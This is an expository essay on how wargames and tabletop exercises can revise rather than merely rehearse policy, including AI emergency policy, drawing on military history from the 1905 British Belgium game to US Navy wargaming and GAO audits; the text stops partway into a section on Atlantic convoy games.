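# Wargames and tabletop exercises as a means of revising AI policy

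## What distinguishes an exercise that revises policy from one that rehearses it?

In a wargame or tabletop exercise, people decide how to respond to an imagined crisis while the organisers record what happens. Armed forces use these exercises to train officers and test war plans, and civil authorities use them to prepare for disasters and attacks. Governments, research institutes and AI companies have begun to use them for emergencies involving advanced AI, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden large increase in what AI systems can do.

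An exercise can rehearse a policy by giving people practice in carrying it out, and it can revise the policy by exposing faults that lead someone to change its text, the authority it grants or the resources behind it. Much AI policy is new and untested by the emergency its drafters had in mind, so an exercise may be the closest thing to a real test that a rule gets. Whether the exercise can show that the rule fails depends on how the organisers set it up.

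### What the formats have in common

*An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985), written for the US Navy, defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without actual forces, in which the players' decisions affect the flow of events and the events in turn affect the players' decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* uses a wider definition that covers any representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and then respond to the consequences, so a contest between AI companies can qualify. If software makes all the decisions, the handbook classes the exercise as computer-assisted analysis, not as a wargame.

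A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of an unfolding fictional scenario, in which participants often play roles. Their decisions have less effect on what happens next than in most wargames. In the version that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recommends to emergency managers in its *HSEEP Manual* (2020), a facilitator presents an event and a list of problems, and the group talks through them. The organisers need not let the answer to one problem change the next. Tabletop exercises and wargames overlap, however, since NATO's handbook counts as a wargame the "seminar", a guided discussion with no formal ruling on what the players' choices lead to.

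A live exercise uses real people and equipment in a simulated emergency. *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis* (Perla and Branting, 1986) compared such exercises with wargames for the navy. A wargame seldom needed more than a few dozen officers and support staff for a few days, and its clock could run faster or slower than real time. A major exercise at sea involved thousands of people, ran in real time, could last weeks, and could cost several orders of magnitude more. Safety rules and training goals also restricted what commanders could decide. Perla and Branting thought exercises were best for measuring how well forces carry out their tasks, and wargames for exploring why people decide as they do. They wanted the navy to combine both with mathematical analysis, an idea Perla later developed as the "cycle of research".

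*Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, by the historian James Halstead, reconstructs a game that the British Army played in 1905 to study sending troops to Belgium. In the fictional opening scenario, a German invasion of France had stalled at the frontier fortresses, and about seven German corps were preparing to go round them through Belgium. Teams played the armies over nine turns. In each turn, players received an intelligence report on the results of their last orders and issued new ones, and umpires then decided the outcome.

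That last step is adjudication. The umpires of 1905 used judgement within a set of regulations. When British and Belgian troops took the town of Ciney on the German flank, the game director concluded that they could not have held it, but that the attack would have thrown German supply into chaos. Other games settle outcomes with a computer model, a fixed table of results, or agreement among the players. Organisers can also introduce events during play, called injects, such as a leaked document or a call from a foreign minister. Injects let organisers control the pressure on players more tightly than a live opponent would allow.

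For the debrief, FEMA recommends one meeting for players as soon as play stops, known as a hotwash, and another for the people who ran and observed the exercise. An after-action report sets out what happened and what should change. The equivalent in 1905 was a report by the game's organiser, Major General James Grierson, which circulated among senior officers.

### Extracting knowledge and communicating it

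Writers on wargaming usually divide games into analytical and educational ones. David Banks of King's College London, whose definitions Halstead quotes, describes analytical games as a source of synthetic data from which researchers can learn something new. Educational games are for the players, who learn a concept, gain information or have an experience they otherwise could not. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly says that analysts learn from the players' decisions, while students learn through their own.

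Few games stay on one side of that line. Halstead, drawing on Johan Elg's 2025 article about the dichotomy, describes the two sides as extracting knowledge and communicating it, and points out that one game can do both even when its organisers have announced only one purpose. This wording is better because it directs attention to who learned what rather than to the event's label.

In April 1914, the Russian General Staff held a war game in Kiev with the stated aim of demonstrating that its deployment plan was correct. The plan was already finished, and many senior commanders in the military districts disliked it. In the game, a German offensive came close to defeating the Russian First Army, which was saved when the scenario sent three of the five German corps in East Prussia west after a British force landed in France. The directors took the Russian victory as confirmation of the plan and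 drew few wider lessons. The organisers could have learned how exposed the First Army was, but they were using the game to promote the plan.

The British game of 1905 went wrong in a different way. Its organisers wrote the scenario on the assumption that Germany would enter Belgium only after some months of war, and mainly south of the river Meuse. No player's decision had produced this assumption, but it came to look like a finding of the game. Halstead traces how it settled into British strategy, where it took years to eradicate.

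Whether a game is analytical or educational does not determine whether it revises policy or rehearses it. A researcher may learn a good deal from a game about how crises escalate without any particular policy being at stake. An official who came to be trained may discover, after failing for an hour, that the procedure is hopeless, and go back to the office and rewrite it. Revision needs both analysis and education, because somebody has to find the fault through play and somebody has to communicate it to a person who can amend the policy.

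### What stays fixed

A better way to tell rehearsal from revision is by whether the organisers hold the plan fixed. In a rehearsal they do, and they judge the players against it, whereas in an exercise that revises policy they treat the players' difficulties as evidence about the plan.

Suppose an AI company's incident plan gives the security team one hour to inform the government that someone has stolen a model, and in the exercise the team takes four. Organisers who take the plan as given will record that the team was slow and schedule more training, while those who are testing the plan will look for the cause of the delay. They may find that more training would not help, because another paragraph of the plan requires the legal department to approve every outside message and no lawyer could do so in time.

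FEMA's manual includes questions for evaluators about whether the plans support the tasks people have to perform and whether the players are familiar with the plans. Plans that don't support the tasks need redrafting, while players who don't know the plans need training. Evaluators are supposed to trace each problem to its root cause, which would show which remedy is needed. An evaluator who assumes from the start that the plan is sound will only ever conclude that the players need training.

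The format of an event only hints at its purpose. According to FEMA, drills require clear plans and measure results against established standards, while the expected products of a tabletop exercise include recommended revisions to plans and policies. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly warns against confusing wargames, which encourage independent decisions, with exercises, which generally judge how well people follow plans and procedures. But a drill can reveal that nobody could carry out the plan as written, and many tabletop exercises only walk officials through a document. The Kiev game had opposing armies, turns and free decisions, but it was still closer to a demonstration than to a test.

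An exercise does not have to open every part of a policy to revision. It may take a country's AI legislation as given and test only the procedure by which one ministry alerts another. The results can then be used to revise the procedure. Unless the organisers also planned to examine the legislation, the results cannot be used to revise it, however badly it fares in play.

### Four marks of a revision exercise

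An exercise's purpose is hard to observe, and organisers seldom admit to staging a demonstration. Judging the quality of its insights is no easier. In *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, a 2025 talk, Banks concedes that there is no clear way to determine a wargame's worth beyond intuition and the norms of the wargaming community. The arrangements around an exercise are easier to check, and four of them indicate that it could revise policy.

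The organisers should be able to name the text or decision being tested. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises designers to stop work until the sponsor, the body that commissions the game, has supplied a problem. One of its example problem statements concerns an inability to prevent some action "under the limits of our current policies", and one of its example aims is to assess whether two plans are consistent with each other. An event held to "explore the implications of advanced AI" tests no particular text or decision, so participants have no specific provision to amend, whatever they conclude.

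The exercise should also have a policy owner, meaning a person or office with authority to change that text, who has agreed to receive the result. The owner may also be the sponsor, as in 1905, when the German Chief of the General Staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, tested his own idea for a war against France alone. When a research institute pays for a game about a law that only a parliament can amend, the sponsor and the owner are different, and somebody has to take the findings to the parliament.

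The most demanding requirement is that some possible result would count against the text, and that the organisers say beforehand what it would be. For a draft rule on AI incidents, that result might be that two agencies each believe the other has the power to order a model offline. Schlieffen's game partly meets this standard. After a first run, his senior staff drew up four French counterattacks, the players tried three of them, and after an interim assessment the staff altered the French plans and played again. But the historian Gerhard Gross, whom Halstead cites, argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French response he considered most dangerous. If so, the game was a rather weak test of his plan. In the 1980s, Perla and Barrett quoted a phrase then common in the defence community, "We proved that in the wargame", and warned that advocacy, intended or not, could turn a game into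 a self-fulfilling prophecy.

FEMA's manual repeatedly uses the word "validate", which also deserves some suspicion because it can mean either a test that the plan might fail or a formality at the end of drafting. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames on their own are not validation tools, and that they reveal gaps in plans "only if the sponsors are willing to accept them".

Finally, the exercise should have a dated process for amending the policy. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) says that corrective actions after an exercise should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "The ministry's legal office will circulate a new text of the notification rule by 1 March" meets these criteria, and an outsider can check on 2 March whether it happened, whereas "Improve coordination between agencies" fails several of them.

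An exercise can have each of the four marks to a greater or lesser degree. The marks describe its design and do not guarantee an outcome. An exercise with all four may reveal no problems, or its findings may lead to no change, while one with none may still unsettle a minister who later changes the law. The outcomes of an exercise therefore need to be measured separately.

### Degrees of change

When organisers report that an exercise "had an impact on policy", they may mean any of four things:

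- *Participants' beliefs.* People leave with a different view of the danger or of the plan, and every document stays as it was.
- *A new playbook.* An organisation adopts a prepared set of steps, roles and authorities for a particular kind of crisis, within the powers it already has.
- *Amended rules.* The policy owner changes the wording of an existing plan, regulation, standard or law.
- *New money or authority.* A legislature, finance ministry or senior official grants funds, staff or legal powers that were not there before.

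Each item on the list generally requires the consent of more people who did not take part in the exercise. Later items are therefore harder to achieve, but they are also easier to verify, because budgets and statutes leave a public record and a change of mind may not. The list is not in order of importance, since a head of government who has stopped believing in a plan may matter more than an amended annex.

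Changed beliefs are the usual product of an exercise but also the least reliable one. FEMA lists changes in perception among the legitimate aims of a tabletop exercise. However, Banks's page *Wargaming Research* lists immersion among the five features that distinguish wargaming from other social science methods, and people who have played through a vivid scenario can come away persuaded of things that the play never established, as British officers did after 1905. Changes to rules or budgets that follow an exercise may already have been under way. Crediting the exercise requires evidence that its findings informed the drafting, such as a memo, a citation, or a clause that addresses a problem the players encountered.

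### What rehearsal is good for

Rehearsing a policy can be as valuable as revising it. Perla and Barrett give the example of a naval student who has learned the range of a ship's radar, the speed of an enemy cruise missile and the firing rate of the defences, and who may even know that together they leave less than a minute to react. Commanding the ship in a game shows the student what that minute is like. Officials who must decide at three in the morning whether to shut down an AI service need similar experience, which even a perfectly written policy cannot give them.

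Rehearsal also introduces people to one another. The first benefits FEMA cites for exercises are familiarity with roles and contact between organisations. A regulator who has spent a day with a company's security chief will know whom to call. Between rivals, contact may be the exercise's only purpose. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, convened on AI and international security. Participants listed tabletop exercises, along with crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports, as measures to build trust and prevent escalation. An exercise could serve those purposes well without changing anyone's policy.

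Good rehearsal need not follow a single plan. Most German staff exercises before 1914 gave officers varied situations that matched no actual war plan. One in late 1905 sent seven-eighths of the army east against Russia, which the plans drafted later that year did not do. Halstead favours the reading that these exercises were meant to train judgement, which is useful when the plan turns out to be wrong. Practising a single procedure has a narrower benefit, since it makes people faster at whatever the procedure prescribes, including the parts that should have been removed.

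## How do militaries turn wargame results into changes of plan?

After a single wargame, officers may suspect that part of a plan is wrong, but they seldom know enough to rewrite it. The players might have been unusually timid, or an umpire might have guessed badly. US defence officials accept this limit, at least in principle. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that officials said no single game should justify a major decision. They and their outside contractors uniformly described wargames as one part of a "cycle of research".

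Peter Perla coined that phrase about 1990 in his book *The Art of Wargaming*. He worked at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that advises the US Navy. *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (Perla, 2022) describes the cycle as wargames, exercises and analysis working together, along with real operations and history, to help people understand how conflict works and may change.

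### What each part contributes

CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021) describes how wargames, analysis and exercises inform one another. Wargames produce questions for analysts and recommendations that forces can try out in an exercise. Analysts develop theories for the next game and possibilities for the next exercise. Exercises give analysts a sense of the realities of warfare and show game designers the practical limits. A companion CNA sheet, *How Wargames Impact Warplans*, says that games inform the decisions in a war plan, analysis builds its data, and exercises perfect the actions it calls for.

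In *Can the Cycle of Research Save American Military Strategy?*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, retired naval officer Pournelle (2019) argues that none of the three methods is enough alone. Analysts can use computer models to work out the forces, crews and supplies a campaign needs, but they have to simplify, and may leave out human behaviour. American analysts may also choose American measures of success, and so miss an enemy response that would neutralise the force they are designing. In a wargame, somebody has the job of finding that response, but wargames often lack the precision that a budget or an order of battle requires. Both models and wargames depend on data from exercises, experiments and weapons tests.

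Vatne, Guttelvik and colleagues (2022) report in *Wargaming for the Purpose of Knowledge Development* that games about allied courses of action exposed gaps in the researchers' own knowledge of particular operations and systems. The games also pointed to shortcomings in their portfolio of scenarios.

### One assumption around the cycle

Suppose a naval plan requires four missile ships on station at all times and assigns ten ships to the task. The planners assume that a ship can fight for four days before its missiles run out, and that it then needs six days to sail 1,200 nautical miles to port at 20 knots (two and a half days), reload (one day), and return (two and a half days). Each ship therefore spends four days in every ten on station, so ten ships are just enough.

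In a wargame of the plan, the officers playing the enemy attack the port early. The adjudicators rule that it is out of action, so the fleet has to use another port twice as far away. Its commander, unsure when more missiles will be delivered, begins to hold fire. The organisers can now investigate how much the plan depends on that port and how commanders behave once they stop trusting their supplies. The game does not prove that the enemy could close the port in a real war, since the adjudicators may have been generous to the attackers.

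Analysts can answer the first question with arithmetic. The longer voyage keeps a ship away for eleven days instead of six, so it is on station for four days in every fifteen. Of ten ships, fewer than three would be there on average. Any absence longer than six days would have made the plan fail. The analysts can also use a combat model to check whether the enemy has enough missiles to close the port.

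They have assumed, without testing it, that loading takes one day. In a live exercise, a crew sails to the distant port and finds that the crane cannot work after dark or in a heavy swell, so loading takes two days. A ship is now away for twelve days, and the average number on station falls to two and a half.

The designers of the next game write the twelve days off station into the rules. Knowing this from the start, players fire more sparingly and make their missiles last six days. Each ship is then on station for six days in every eighteen, so ten ships keep a little over three there, and the planners would need twelve to keep four. The analysts would probably have missed this, because they had assumed a ship's missiles always last four days, when that partly depends on the commander. The game also raises the question of how many enemy ships get past a fleet that is saving its missiles.

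The planners now know enough to amend the plan. They can assign two more ships, negotiate access to a nearer port, buy equipment for reloading at sea, or settle for three ships on station. The fleet commander may be able to lower the requirement alone, but the port and the equipment would require diplomats and a budget, respectively.

In May 2022, GAO staff watched the second of three US Navy games about supplying naval forces under attack in the Pacific. It involved more than 200 people from over 40 organisations, including players from Australia and Japan. Its designers drew on the results of the first game and two related CNA games. The Navy concluded that the most useful investments were those that gave commanders flexibility, many of them fairly cheap. It planned to use the results in its logistics concepts and in decisions about resources. GAO recorded these uses as intentions, so the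 example shows more clearly how one game can inform the next than how a game changes a plan.

### Halsey Alfa

Repeating the cycle takes people who can stay with one problem for years. The Halsey Alfa Group at the US Naval War College has studied war with a major naval power in East Asia since 2003. Two professors, Jim FitzSimonds and Craig Koerner, started it with 12 students, according to *US Naval War Colleges Halsey Alfa Group Celebrates Two Decades of Wargaming*. A sister group, Halsey Bravo, studies conflict with Iran. In *Building Warfighting Competence*, LaVopa, a naval commander who spent almost two years in the programme, names China as Halsey Alfa's opponent. LaVopa reports that the programme runs three ten-week games a year and has completed more than 100 across the two groups.

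Koerner explained the method at a 2022 forum (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). Students play both sides, need not follow doctrine, and repeat two or three scenarios to see which results recur. Adjudicators assess every shot with tables that the group builds from real operations, exercises, experiments, weapons tests, Pentagon campaign analyses, intelligence assessments and its own earlier games. Evidence from every part of Perla's cycle is thus used to set the rules of the next game. Both teams can consult most of the tables, so they can see why an attack failed and dispute the figure used.

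According to LaVopa, the games look only two years ahead, which prevents players from winning with undelivered weapons and keeps the results relevant to plans that commanders might have to carry out soon. LaVopa writes that over the years, aircraft carriers, tactical aircraft based within 2,000 nautical miles of the fighting, and interceptors against cruise and ballistic missiles have become less important in the games. Passive defences have become more important, as have weapons that can penetrate enemy defences when the ship or aircraft that launches them cannot.

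A pattern across dozens of games deserves more weight than one victory or defeat, but it could still come from an error in the tables that all the games share. Koerner conceded that some effects are very hard to model, such as a headquarters being too busy to notice one vulnerable unit. LaVopa reassures readers that no student at more than 25 briefings for future ship commanders and their deputies found fault with the analysis. That is weak evidence, because LaVopa also reports that many officers who join the programme know little about rival systems.

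It is harder to tell how widely the results are used. The U.S. Naval War College's *Halsey Alfa Group* describes them as a basis for operational planning and says they go to forces in the theatre and to the most senior levels of the Navy. *Rolling the Iron Dice* (Perla, Ewell and colleagues, 2019) credits the group with influencing fleet exercises and informing Navy decisions on programmes and operations. Neither source names a plan that changed, possibly because the games are secret. The officers LaVopa briefed kept asking why nobody in the fleet was sharing or using the findings.

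Players can also carry a game's results into their next jobs. Pournelle writes that in the 1980s, captains in the Chief of Naval Operations' Strategic Studies Group used games and analysis to work out how aircraft, ships and submarines could hunt Soviet submarines together. They then took up leadership posts in the fleet and put the tactics into practice. This avoids having to persuade someone who has only read about the game, but it works only when the players' next jobs give them the authority to act. LaVopa estimates that fewer than three per cent of the college's resident American graduates each year can take part in the Halsey programmes.

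### Repeated games inside the Pentagon

Jon Compton, an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, took part in a more concentrated version of the cycle. *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming* (Compton 2019) describes six-month studies in which a team might create up to five game systems and play 20 to 30 games. Perla and colleagues identify this as work at the Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which advises the secretary on what to buy. The team included commercial board game designers, analysts and subject experts. It used strict adjudication rules and as few outside players as possible.

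Between games, analysts ran or built models to test the games' assumptions. If a game's result depended on one side's ability to sink a convoy, for instance, they could calculate whether that side had the range and the weapons before anyone relied on the result. A single study might move from a tactical engagement to the politics of a whole region. Compton says the work had direct and significant effects on net assessments (comparisons of rival powers' strengths), operational plans and major purchases, but gives no example an outsider could check.

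Other wargamers have tried to fix the order in which the games should come. Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026), in *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, propose a sequence for force design, the long process of deciding what kind of force a service will need. They had watched the US Marine Corps play 20 major wargames in two years for its reform plan, Force Design 2030, without any formal process for organising them. Their sequence asks one main question at a time:

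1. *Problem.* Will conditions in 10 or 20 years differ enough to require a different force?
2. *Concept.* Is there a way to fight that deals with the problem? Players try the existing approach and then the new one, with the same forces.
3. *Gaps.* Where does today's force fail when it tries to carry out the concept?
4. *Capabilities.* What would a remedy have to do, in measurable terms?
5. *Solutions.* Which equipment or organisation meets those requirements? Younger officers join in, since they will probably be the ones using it.

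In the missile-ship example, the third game would show that ten ships cannot keep four on station. In the fourth, analysts would work out that ships that fight for six days must reload and return within nine days. Players in the fifth would compare a nearer port with equipment for reloading at sea. Ambler and colleagues warn against introducing solutions early because somebody who brought that equipment into the third game would probably discover only the gaps it could fill.

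The riskiest step is the fourth, where designers turn opinions into requirements that will guide spending. If players in the last game find that a requirement makes no sense, the organisers can trace the error to the step where it began. That helps only if senior leaders are willing to reopen a problem they accepted several years and many contracts ago. The sequence is a proposal that the Pentagon has not adopted as a standard.

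### Who should own the cycle?

In his article, Compton complained about the organisations that run wargames for the Pentagon. In his view, they gathered experts in a room, divided them into teams and reported what happened. Some of these events cost a million dollars and produced findings such as "Cyber will be very important in future warfights". He wanted the organisations to take "analytical ownership", which meant designing a whole programme of research around a problem, deciding where games belonged in it, and explaining why the results came out as they did. He claimed that no research centre, contractor or university had shown the slightest interest in doing this.

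Perla and five colleagues at CNA, one of the organisations Compton had criticised, replied twelve days later. They agreed that the Pentagon should combine games with analysis and exercises, and they saw Compton's project as the cycle of research under another name. But they thought he had given the job to the wrong people. They argued that strategists, programme managers and commanders are responsible for the problem, so they should specify what they want to learn and decide what the results mean for them. Contractors can meet those requirements but should not set them. They also said that CNA had tried to integrate the methods whenever its sponsors were open to it.

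Perla's group had the better case about authority, and Compton's example supports it, since his studies worked under government leadership. A contractor cannot order a fleet to test a crane. Officials later told GAO that outside providers had trouble obtaining classified data and could not compel military operators to take part in games, which sometimes led players to flawed conclusions. Compton's complaint about quality still stands, because a commander who receives only a narrative of the game cannot tell which results depended on a doubtful assumption. The provider has to record how the adjudicators reached their rulings so that an analyst can test those rulings, whoever leads the wider research. Leaving control with the officials responsible for the problem also carries a risk, since they may already have a preferred answer.

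The two sides also disagreed about what makes a game credible. For Compton, it was the models and the strict rules. Perla's group objected that since the 1960s the Pentagon had judged every method by the standards of systems analysis, which were too narrow for games. Jeremy Sepinsky, a member of that group, went further at the 2022 forum, arguing that people are so bad at predicting their own future decisions that more precise combat models do little to make a game's story more accurate (Burns and colleagues). His argument is persuasive when the issue is whether a president would authorise a strike, but much less so for a resupply time, because a wrong figure will mislead even players who decide exactly as they would in war.

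Pournelle, writing between the two, largely agreed with Compton's criticism but thought it too sweeping. He wanted the secretary of defense to lead the effort and the services to work from common scenarios, so that modellers and game designers would at least study the same war. Perla and colleagues suspected that such scenarios might become "just another bureaucratic box to check" while designers found ways around them.

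### Where results get stuck

Pournelle traces the decline of the cycle to the end of the Cold War, when budget cuts and uncertainty about the main threat weakened leaders' support for it. Analysts, wargamers and the people who ran exercises went back to working separately. The joint and service staffs also assessed proposed forces too late, after the budget process had chosen them and there was little opportunity to compare them with real alternatives.

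By 2015, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work was warning that the military's ability to conduct wargames had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. A departmental review that year concluded that results were "neither shared laterally across the defense enterprise nor up the chain" to senior decision-makers, according to an article by Garrett Heath and Oleg Svet for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Without this sharing, other commands may repeat a game or make plans without knowing about it, and the person responsible for the policy never learns that the plan has a fault.

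The Pentagon responded with a Wargaming Repository, where organisations could post results, and a fund of $10 million a year for games on leaders' priorities. Heath ran the office that took over both in 2017, and his article with Svet reports encouraging figures. The Repository held more than 750 entries, which over 800 officials had viewed more than 14,000 times. Organisations that had not run the game they were viewing accounted for 73 per cent of the views. Organisers had briefed senior leaders on 52 of the 54 games that the fund supported between May 2016 and August 2018.

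These figures show that information reached people, but a page view or a briefing does not mean that a plan changed. The article's one public example does involve changes to planning. In April 2018 the head of US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies, told Congress that lessons from a wargame "drove changes in how we plan" for attrition, cyberattack and mobilisation, among other things. His command had both sponsored the game and been responsible for the planning, so it could use the findings without having to pass them to another organisation.

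GAO's later audit was less favourable to the Repository. Between August 2021 and April 2023, GAO staff gathered documents and views from more than 50 organisations, examined wargame data for fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and observed two large games. Several wargaming officials in the armed services had never heard of the Repository, and others thought nobody maintained it any more. Most organisations were not required to upload anything. Some found it hard to navigate or said its entries contained nothing they could act on. The Joint Staff, the Army, the Navy and the National Reconnaissance Office had also created separate systems that did not regularly exchange data. Sponsors planning new games therefore had no complete record of earlier ones, and analysts could not easily compare many games about the same adversary.

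The shortage of wargamers was most serious at the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. These commands write the operational plans and are supposed to wargame the options in them, but eight of the eleven told GAO that they lacked the resources to meet their wargaming needs. The Naval War College could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its games.

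GAO also looked at what wargamers consider good practice. Officials named ten handbooks and other guides, from which an analyst extracted 13 common principles for designing, running, documenting and analysing games. A second analyst checked the list, and defence officials generally agreed with it. The principles therefore represent a professional consensus, but GAO did not test whether games that follow them produce better decisions. Such a test would be difficult. Officials said they could seldom trace a policy outcome to one game, because a game should be part of a series that includes other kinds of evidence. Following Perla's cycle more closely therefore makes it harder to tell which part of the cycle changed the plan.

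The Department of Defense agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations in 2023. GAO now counts three as implemented and seven as open:

| Recommendation | Responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the use of internal and outside wargame providers | Department of Defense | Open |
| Address any risks or gaps in that use | Department of Defense | Open |
| Adopt a department-wide approach to sharing wargame data | Department of Defense | Open |
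| Name an organisation to keep a master calendar of games | Department of Defense | Open |
| Require organisations to report planned games for the calendar | Department of Defense | Open |
| Evaluate standard education and qualifications for wargamers | Army; Marine Corps (one each) | Open |
| Evaluate standard education and qualifications for wargamers | Navy; Air Force; Space Force (one each) | Implemented |

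The three finished items all concern training. The Navy, for example, has set qualifications for the people who direct, develop and analyse games, and in 2026 the Naval War College developed a two-week introductory course. The recommendations that would help one organisation find and use another's results are all still open, and as of December 2025 the department had given GAO no update on any of them. In March 2026, Ambler and colleagues urged the Pentagon to reconvene the Defense Wargaming Alignment Group, a forum where the services used to tell one another about their games.

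## Have wargames changed war plans in practice?

Current war plans are secret, so historians can more easily test whether wargames change plans by studying older cases, whose files they can read. For each case, they need to know what the plan was before the game, what happened in play, what planners changed afterwards, and what evidence connects the change to the game. An accurate forecast does not show that a game changed a plan, since leaders may have ignored the forecast.

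Wargaming enthusiasts have often claimed more than the evidence supports. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, credits an 1895 wargame with persuading Congress to fund the Cape Cod Canal. But a private company built the canal, which opened in 1914, and the federal government did not buy it until 1928.

### Three armies before 1914

At the start of 1905, Britain had no serious plan for sending an army to the Continent. Major General Grierson, the General Staff's Director of Military Operations, left a conference on imperial strategy that January intending to explore the idea in a game. William Robertson, who commanded the German team, concluded that British troops had little chance of stopping a German advance through Belgium unless they arrived quickly and in considerable strength. But the organisers had assumed from the start that the troops would need at least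 three weeks to arrive, so the game could illustrate the effects of a delay but not show how long it would be.

Halstead finds it hard to trace any strategic decision to the 1905 game. Grierson's report impressed Sir John French, the future commander of the British Expeditionary Force, who expected to start rereading it the same night. Robertson, however, could only presume that the government had heard the results. The army revised its mobilisation plans in 1910, but Halstead sees no direct causal link to the game.

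Other writers have credited the game with more. Andrew Wilson, in an older book on wargaming, claimed that it brought about staff talks with the French army. Halstead replies that Britain turned back to the French General Staff only at the end of 1906, partly because the Belgian army was in a poor state and the French army was efficient. The German march through Belgium was a premise of the scenario, so no player discovered it, although according to the UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook the game allowed Britain "to presciently anticipate the Schlieffen plan".

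The game's clearest effect on British strategy was harmful, because strategists treated the scenario's assumptions about when and where Germany would enter Belgium as findings. Even for this effect, the causal evidence is incomplete, since Halstead allows that the assumptions may already have been common in the army. The game was useful in that the British players had to draw up an embarkation programme before play began, which turned a vague ambition into a practical problem.

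Schlieffen's games of the same year tested a more definite idea, a sweep through Belgium that crossed the Seine west of Paris. He commanded the German side, and his best staff officers tried different French counterattacks over three rounds. The sweep defeated France in the games, and Schlieffen set out the idea in a memorandum in 1906.

It is harder to establish what the games changed in the German plan. The surviving accounts describe changes to the French side, and historians have these accounts only because participants kept them among their personal papers. The General Staff burned most or all copies of its deployment plans once they went out of date, so nobody can compare the versions from before and after the games.

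Other German games are weak evidence of what the missing plans contained. The historian Terence Zuber used staff exercises from 1906 and 1908, in which German forces counterattacked against French invasions, to argue that Schlieffen never meant to carry out the sweep. Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross replied that such exercises had no significant role in war planning. Halstead notes that the army circulated the records more widely than it would have circulated real plans, which suggests that Foley and Gross are right.

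Schlieffen had tested the sweep for a war against France alone, while Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan. In 1914 his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, used it in a war on two fronts. The games therefore provided no evidence for the version Germany carried out, even if they had justified some confidence in the original idea.

In 1911, while the Russian General Staff was still developing its new mobilisation schedule, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, tried to organise a large game in a whole wing of the Winter Palace. It would test both the plan and the performance of senior officers. Halstead recounts that Grand Duke Nicholas, the Tsar's cousin and the head of the St Petersburg district, objected to putting generals through "examinations" and persuaded the Tsar to cancel the game. Of the Russian games, this one had the best chance of revising the plan, but Sukhomlinov's decision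 to test the generals as well gave powerful men a reason to stop it.

The plan did change soon afterwards, without a game. The new schedule moved Russia's main effort from East Prussia, against Germany, to Galicia, against Austria-Hungary. Heads of the military districts disagreed so strongly that in February 1912 the General Staff agreed to two versions, one mainly against Austria-Hungary and one against Germany. Nikolai Kliuev, chief of staff of the Warsaw district, still thought the first version assigned too few troops to Galicia, and the General Staff transferred him to the Caucasus. Because it could not transfer every critic, it held the Kiev game in April 1914 to persuade those who remained.

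The Kiev game opened with a German attack on Russia, and the Russian armies were only beginning their own invasion of East Prussia when the game ended. It dealt mostly with Galicia, where the Russians enveloped the Austro-Hungarian army around Lemberg, now Lviv. Halstead shows that it is wrong to describe the game, as writers on wargaming often have, as an ignored warning of the Russian disaster in East Prussia that August and September, when the Germans defeated two separated armies in turn.

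The directors did pass over one warning, the First Army's near-collapse, which happened because it had not finished mobilising its reserve divisions and the Second Army was too far away to help. Japanese officers went further when they gamed the attack on Midway in 1942. Their umpires twice rejected inconvenient results, according to *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016).

### War Plan Orange

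The strongest case for influence on a major war plan comes from the US Navy. Its plan for war with Japan, code-named Orange, changed a great deal over the decades. Early versions sent the fleet quickly across the Pacific to the Philippines, while later ones had it advance in stages and capture island bases on the way. It was a "slow, fitful journey from hubris to sobriety", in the words of The National Interest's *Could The U.S. Navy's War Plan Orange (For Fighting Japan) Be Used Against China?*

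Games formed the core of the curriculum at the Naval War College between the world wars. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that the games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the fleet that won in the Pacific. The college was the Navy's main think tank for much of the period, and it used games to test strategies, tactics, types of warship and the uses of naval aviation. Exercises at sea could not test all of this, because the Navy could hardly rehearse a campaign through Japanese-held islands and had only one small, experimental aircraft carrier until late 1927.

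Friedman writes that the two most important decisions the games helped shape were the role of naval aviation and the final form of the war plan against Japan. The games and the college lost influence after 1933, but by then the Navy had made most of the key choices.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later remarked that nothing in the war had surprised him except kamikaze tactics, because the games had covered everything else. The wargame researcher Jacob Ganz repeated the remark at the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024). The remark is good evidence that the games prepared officers for the war, but weaker evidence that they changed the plan, since officers can also become familiar with a plan's problems by rehearsing it unchanged.

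There were also other reasons to change the plan. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which made a quick advance riskier regardless of the games at Newport. The fleet was also learning from its own exercises. The college could advise, but planners in Washington wrote War Plan Orange. Friedman wrote his history under a government contract, and it was published by the Navy, which has some interest in the story. None of this refutes his argument. Years of games about the same enemy, played by officers who went on to staff and command the fleet, probably influenced the plan, but it is hard to say how much of the change would have happened without the games.

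### Convoy drills in the Atlantic

Britain's Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) offers more direct evidence. From early 1942 its staff, many of them from the Women's Royal Naval Service, used games to study and teach the defence of Atlantic convoys against German submarines. Parkin (2020), in *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*, describes how they used the floor as a giant board to represent a wolfpack attack.

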